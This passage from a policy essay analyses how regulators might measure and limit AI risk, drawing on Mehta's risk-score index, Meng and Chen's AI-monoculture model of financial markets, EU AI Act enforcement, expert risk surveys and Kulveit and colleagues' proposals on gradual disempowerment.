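The agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25, which would give a score of about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mehta proposes that regulators use this higher score. The top tier in his example starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the agent falls into it only under these upper estimates. He describes all the thresholds as illustrative, and a pilot scheme would have to set real ones.

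The cautious rule penalizes secrecy, since a developer that reveals less gets a wider range and a higher score. Mehta says that incomplete disclosure pushed this agent into the top tier, and the disclosure he calls incomplete was about its tools, which affect autonomy. But the uncertainty about reach matters more. If the developer had described every tool and confirmed the autonomy estimate of 0.70, the agent would still have been in the top tier, with a score of 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> at a reach of 0.25. With autonomy at 0.85 and reach at exactly 0.15, the score is only about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

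Mehta also counts the hours people have spent trying to make the system misbehave, giving less weight to testers who have limited access or depend on the developer. The developer's own staff spent 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Outside contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 count as 32. The total is 588, below the minimum of 1,000. A third measure, of how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure, is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would therefore have to restrict the agent's network access, cut it off from the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

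These penalties differ most from bank capital in how they deal with losses. Capital absorbs a loss after it happens, while testing only makes a loss less likely. Mehta usefully copies the capital rules' demand for more protection as risk rises, but a developer that passes his tests has no cushion if something still goes wrong.

The index also captures little of social dependence. The closest measure is reach, which covers the users and other systems a model can affect, but Mehta scores it relative to the most widely deployed model. If every AI system doubled its reach, every reach score would stay the same. This may be acceptable for deciding which system needs attention first, but a regulator who used the same scale for structural risk would miss that growth.

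### When a rough index is worse than none

Mehta raises the false-assurance objection against his own measures, and he is fairly harsh about it. They are estimates built on other estimates, and the American agency he has in mind is currently disinclined to enforce anything. His reply depends on the exercises that are supposed to show whether the measures are wrong.

The exercises he describes would time how long officials take to sort a report and how long an intruder stays undetected, and would check whether developers adopt fixes and disclose what happened. They would test the response well but reveal little about whether a system scoring 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> is more dangerous than one scoring 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Officials could test that by staging the same break-in at systems with high and low scores and comparing the damage. Mehta's reply is therefore sound in principle for laboratories,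 but it needs this extra kind of exercise.

An index of influence would be harder to defend. Suppose a government publishes a score of 82 out of 100, and two years later cites it as a reason to let AI replace lay magistrates. Nobody could run an exercise to show that 82 was wrong. The government could reduce this danger by publishing the components without a total, or by using the index only to add safeguards, never to remove them. Mehta might dislike the second idea, since he thinks rules that relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

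Having no index can also mislead people. If nobody publishes figures on how many courts could work without AI, people may assume that all of them could. For skills, a rough figure is probably better than none, because a test can show if it's wrong. For influence, the objection to using a rough figure seems right until a country has defined the harm.

### A measure of AI monoculture in markets

Financial markets are easier to measure, even when the risk comes from AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, study AI monoculture, in which many investors rely on AI systems that make the same mistakes. They summarise the danger in one number:

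r = adoption × similarity × feedback ÷ price impact

Adoption is the share of investors using AI, and similarity is how closely their systems' signals agree. Feedback is how much the systems' predictions change the values they predict, and price impact is how much a given amount of trading moves prices. Losses in a crash are then multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the further loss that each dollar of loss causes. If r is 0.35, an initial loss of $1 leads to another 35 cents, which leads to another 12 cents, and so on, for a total of $1.54. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, so crash losses would be 18 to 54 percent larger.

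Meng and Chen used 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported to the securities regulator. Between 2013–2016 and 2017–2022, the average similarity of large managers' portfolios rose by about 12 percent, and the overlap in their ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 percent. Index funds or the growth of a few technology companies could also have caused this. Meng and Chen checked for such explanations in several ways, and call their causal evidence suggestive. Their estimate of r is quite uncertain because they infer an adoption rate of 70 percent from how portfolios converged rather than by counting AI users directly.

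Still, more work could reduce this uncertainty. Managers already report their holdings, and economists can compare the estimate with the dollar losses from crashes. They could not simply apply the same formula to ministries, because nobody has specified what the ministries would lose.

### Reports, and who should make them

Compulsory reporting needs a record, someone with the power to demand it, and a question to ask. On Mehta's reporting form, developers state where they use a system, what it can do, how secure it is and how it scores on his three measures. To cover dependence, a government could ask every organisation that uses AI the questions that the two insurers would answer differently.

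Mehta's treatment of secrecy would work well here. If a tax office can't say how many of its officials could process a return without AI, the regulator should assume that none could until the office shows otherwise. The regulator can then start without good data, and the office has a reason to produce some. For influence, the problem with reporting is the question itself, so a longer form would not help.

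A government also has to decide which organisations matter most. Mehta would give the strictest treatment to developers with very capable systems, a large share of computing power or many dependent customers. For structural risk, the important institutions are mostly users of AI, such as courts, tax authorities, police forces, armies and the largest employers. A legislature could quickly list most of them without an index.

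Supervising them would be harder, because many belong to the state. Unlike a bank supervisor, a government that examined its own police would be judging itself. Some outside scrutiny already exists, because parliaments have auditors who inspect ministries. But these auditors can usually only recommend changes, not order them.

The reports could also be dangerous. Mehta worries that a government might use information from developers to spy on or coerce them. He proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review of important decisions, and a requirement that the legislature regularly renew the scheme. These protections would matter even more for structural risk. A detailed register of the officials whose cooperation a government still needs would show citizens how much influence they have left, but it would also help the government choose whose jobs to automate next.

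### Limits on concentration

To limit any one supplier's share of a market, governments need figures on who buys from whom, which they can get from contracts and accounts. There are therefore few obstacles to such a limit. It would make an outage less damaging and could stop one company from gaining too much political power.

Using more suppliers might not make AI systems more varied. Mehta lists ways in which separate developers can share a weakness, including common training data, cloud providers and software tools, and staff who move between companies. A bank that splits its work between two suppliers gains little if both models learned the same mistake from the same data. Regulators would have to look at how often the models fail together, which they can test.

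Even real variety would help only somewhat. Meng and Chen put similarity at about 0.60. If a rule reduced it to 0.50 and nothing else changed, the upper estimate of r would fall from 0.35 to about 0.29, and crash losses would be 41 percent larger instead of 54 percent. In their simulation, a rule of this kind helped modestly. The most effective single rule, which limited how much weight investors could place on AI relative to human judgement, reduced volatility by 26 percent. Though simulated, this result suggests that diversifying suppliers is a poor substitute for keeping people involved.

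Strict rules can also increase concentration if only large developers can afford to comply. Mehta would make requirements proportional to a developer's capability and fund tools that smaller developers could use. A concentration limit is therefore feasible and probably worth having to guard against the centralisation of power, but a government could still have little need for its citizens even if twenty suppliers were competing.

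### A week without AI

An organisation could stress-test its dependence on AI by turning its AI off for a week and seeing what happens. This requires someone with the power to order the test, systems that staff can turn off safely, and a standard for passing. A government can already order its own offices to do this.

Suppose a tax office processes 50,000 returns a week with AI but only 30,000 without it. A week without AI leaves a backlog of 20,000. If the office can process 55,000 a week once the AI is back, it needs four weeks to catch up. To make the test less disruptive, the government could test one office in ten, chosen at random, and forbid the other offices from lending staff to those being tested. It might count the test as passed if people who urgently needed refunds got them on time. This standard is a matter of judgement, but most people would accept something close to it.

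Hospitals should not turn off a system that finds tumours just to see how many the doctors miss. They could instead ask doctors to read some of the same scans without seeing the AI's answers, so that patients lose nothing. This would test the doctors' skill but not the hospital's ability to work at full speed without the AI, so a hospital would also need a staffing plan for an outage.

Mehta makes a related proposal that developers be required to prepare plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model. He expects the plans to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. That seems right for dependencies inside the developer, but a developer may not know that a court in another country relies on its model, so users would have to be tested too.

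This tool probably reduces structural risk the most for the effort involved. It requires no new theory, and an organisation that fails the test learns what to fix. But as with the first insurer, an organisation that passes might still be able to manage without its people.

### Ratios, booms and rescues

A capital-like ratio compares what an organisation has in reserve with what it might need. If a hospital has 120 urgent scans a day and its radiologists could read 150 without AI, its ratio is 125 percent. If some radiologists retire and the rest can read only 90, the ratio falls to 75 percent, and a regulator could require the hospital to train more radiologists. The hospital might respond by calling fewer scans urgent, much as banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safe, so the regulator would have to check how it classifies scans. These are ordinary difficulties, but a ratio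 can't be calculated for influence because there is no common unit for measuring it.

A countercyclical buffer depends on there being a cycle to respond to. Mehta's version would tighten the rules when AI capabilities advance unusually fast and relax them when progress slows, based on an index of how quickly the industry's combined risk scores are rising. As with the credit-to-GDP gap, officials could depart from the index if they explained why. This design makes some sense for developers racing each other.

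Structural risk might never produce a surge. Suppose the share of a government's work that only AI can do rises by a steady 3 percentage points a year, from 10 percent to 70 percent over twenty years. An index that detects acceleration would never give a warning. The credit-to-GDP gap would have the same defect, because a trend line fits a steady rise perfectly. Officials would need a limit on the level itself to notice the change, and they would have to agree on how much is too much.

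Releasing the buffer makes more sense for skills than for citizens' influence. A hospital that has kept extra radiologists in practice can use them during an outage. But nobody would want a government to reduce its citizens' influence in hard times, even if it planned to restore it later.

A government could also act as a provider of last resort for AI, by keeping spare computing power and a copy of a model ready in case a supplier failed. This is feasible and would prevent some emergencies, but it would not restore human influence. Like other dependable back-ups, it would also encourage organisations to dismiss staff who could do the work without AI. Bank rescues similarly encourage banks to take risks, which is one reason governments pair them with capital rules. A last-resort AI service would need a rule that its users keep some staff practised in doing the work themselves.

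### What European law can already do

In the European Union, companies that offer general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, and that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that the law presumes to carry systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents, according to Mehta.

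*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before these powers began, less than a quarter of the number who worked on the American stress test in 2009. More money would help, but mainly with dangerous models rather than well-behaved ones that make people unnecessary.

Some legal requirements are more relevant to structural risk. Since August 2026, companies have had to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it, although systems already on the market had until 2 December. Statisticians could use the marks to estimate how much of what people watch and read comes from AI, one of the things Kulveit and colleagues would track. The estimate would miss content whose marks someone had removed, and would not show how much the rest influenced people.

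Officials are also watching how far AI automates its own development. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's AI Office presented an advisory forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review covers only one industry, but it at least considers whether people or AI do the work, as well as what might go wrong.

Rules for high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027 in areas where a loss of influence would matter, such as recruitment, credit, policing and the courts. But the rules apply to individual AI systems, so a court might use ten compliant systems and still have too few judges to work without them. In the United States, Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot because, he notes, neither of the two agencies he considers has the power to make developers report incidents.

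European policy also encourages more delegation to AI. On 30 November 2026, the Commission's president received a plan to speed up the use of AI in healthcare, transport, farming, defence, manufacturing and robotics. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) describes ten initiatives, each with steps for the next twelve months. The Commission stresses that AI must preserve human agency, and better hospitals and factories would be valuable. But a plan that sets adoption targets could easily set one for fallback skills too, while organisations are still deciding which staff to keep. This would probably cost much less than retraining people later.

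These powers could therefore give regulators some of the records they lack, but none of them limits how far an institution may reduce its reliance on people.

### What experts expect from mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a rough idea of how much ordinary policy might help. In late 2025, the study's 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

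| Risk | Business as usual (%) | With pragmatic efforts (%) | Approximate fall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 | 44 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 | 43 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0 | 11 | 39 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 7 | 58 |

Power centralisation is the closest of these to gradual disempowerment, and its estimated risk falls the least. One expert thought that developers' ability to capture the benefits of AI created self-reinforcing dynamics that would be hard to reverse with technical measures alone. The study concludes that such problems should be addressed mainly through competition policy, labour protections and other forms of governance, rather than by developers' safety teams.

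Competitive dynamics, in which developers or countries race each other, are also structural, yet the experts estimate that their risk would fall by more than half. This counts against any simple rule that structural risks are the hardest to reduce. But the estimate may partly reflect the scenario's assumption that everyone is already making sensible efforts. Under that assumption, much of the race has already stopped, and the scenario does not explain how the competitors came to agree.

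The differences between the rows are too small to support strong conclusions. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, the estimate for power centralisation under business as usual could plausibly have been from 12 to 25 percent, and different people may have imagined different policies. Five years is also a short time for gradual disempowerment. According to the study, its scale may make sudden security disasters easier to imagine than slow social changes. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts chose the risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when they rated severity.

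No one asked the experts which policies would work or what they would cost, so the study leaves tractability "untouched" by its own description. The figures are mild evidence that experts don't regard structural risks as hopeless, but they don't show whether a government should spend additional money on reporting or on a definition of harm.

### Limits that need no index

Some rules would work without a measure of how much influence citizens have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets AI systems may own, and taxing the income from AI to pay for human participation. A legislature could, for example, require a person to decide every criminal sentence.

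The EU already uses simple prohibitions elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Authorities can enforce this ban without measuring its benefit to society. It also helps that few people defend the banned product, whereas many would defend an AI that made courts faster.

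Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Following the limits often means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more reason they have to get around them. A judge who must approve sixty AI-drafted criminal sentences an hour has one minute for each, so she would decide very little even with the law requiring her approval still in force. Before anyone was sentenced, inspectors could slip drafts with obvious errors into her pile and count how many she caught. This would test whether she was paying attention, which is much easier to measure than AI's influence.

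Countries that adopt such limits may also fall behind those that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues think success would depend on international coordination. They still think the limits could be important steps towards something more durable. The value of a temporary limit depends on what people do with the time. If a limit on AI in the courts lasts five years before competition erodes it, it could be very valuable to a country that needs four years to agree on what harm to prevent, but much less valuable to one that needs twenty.
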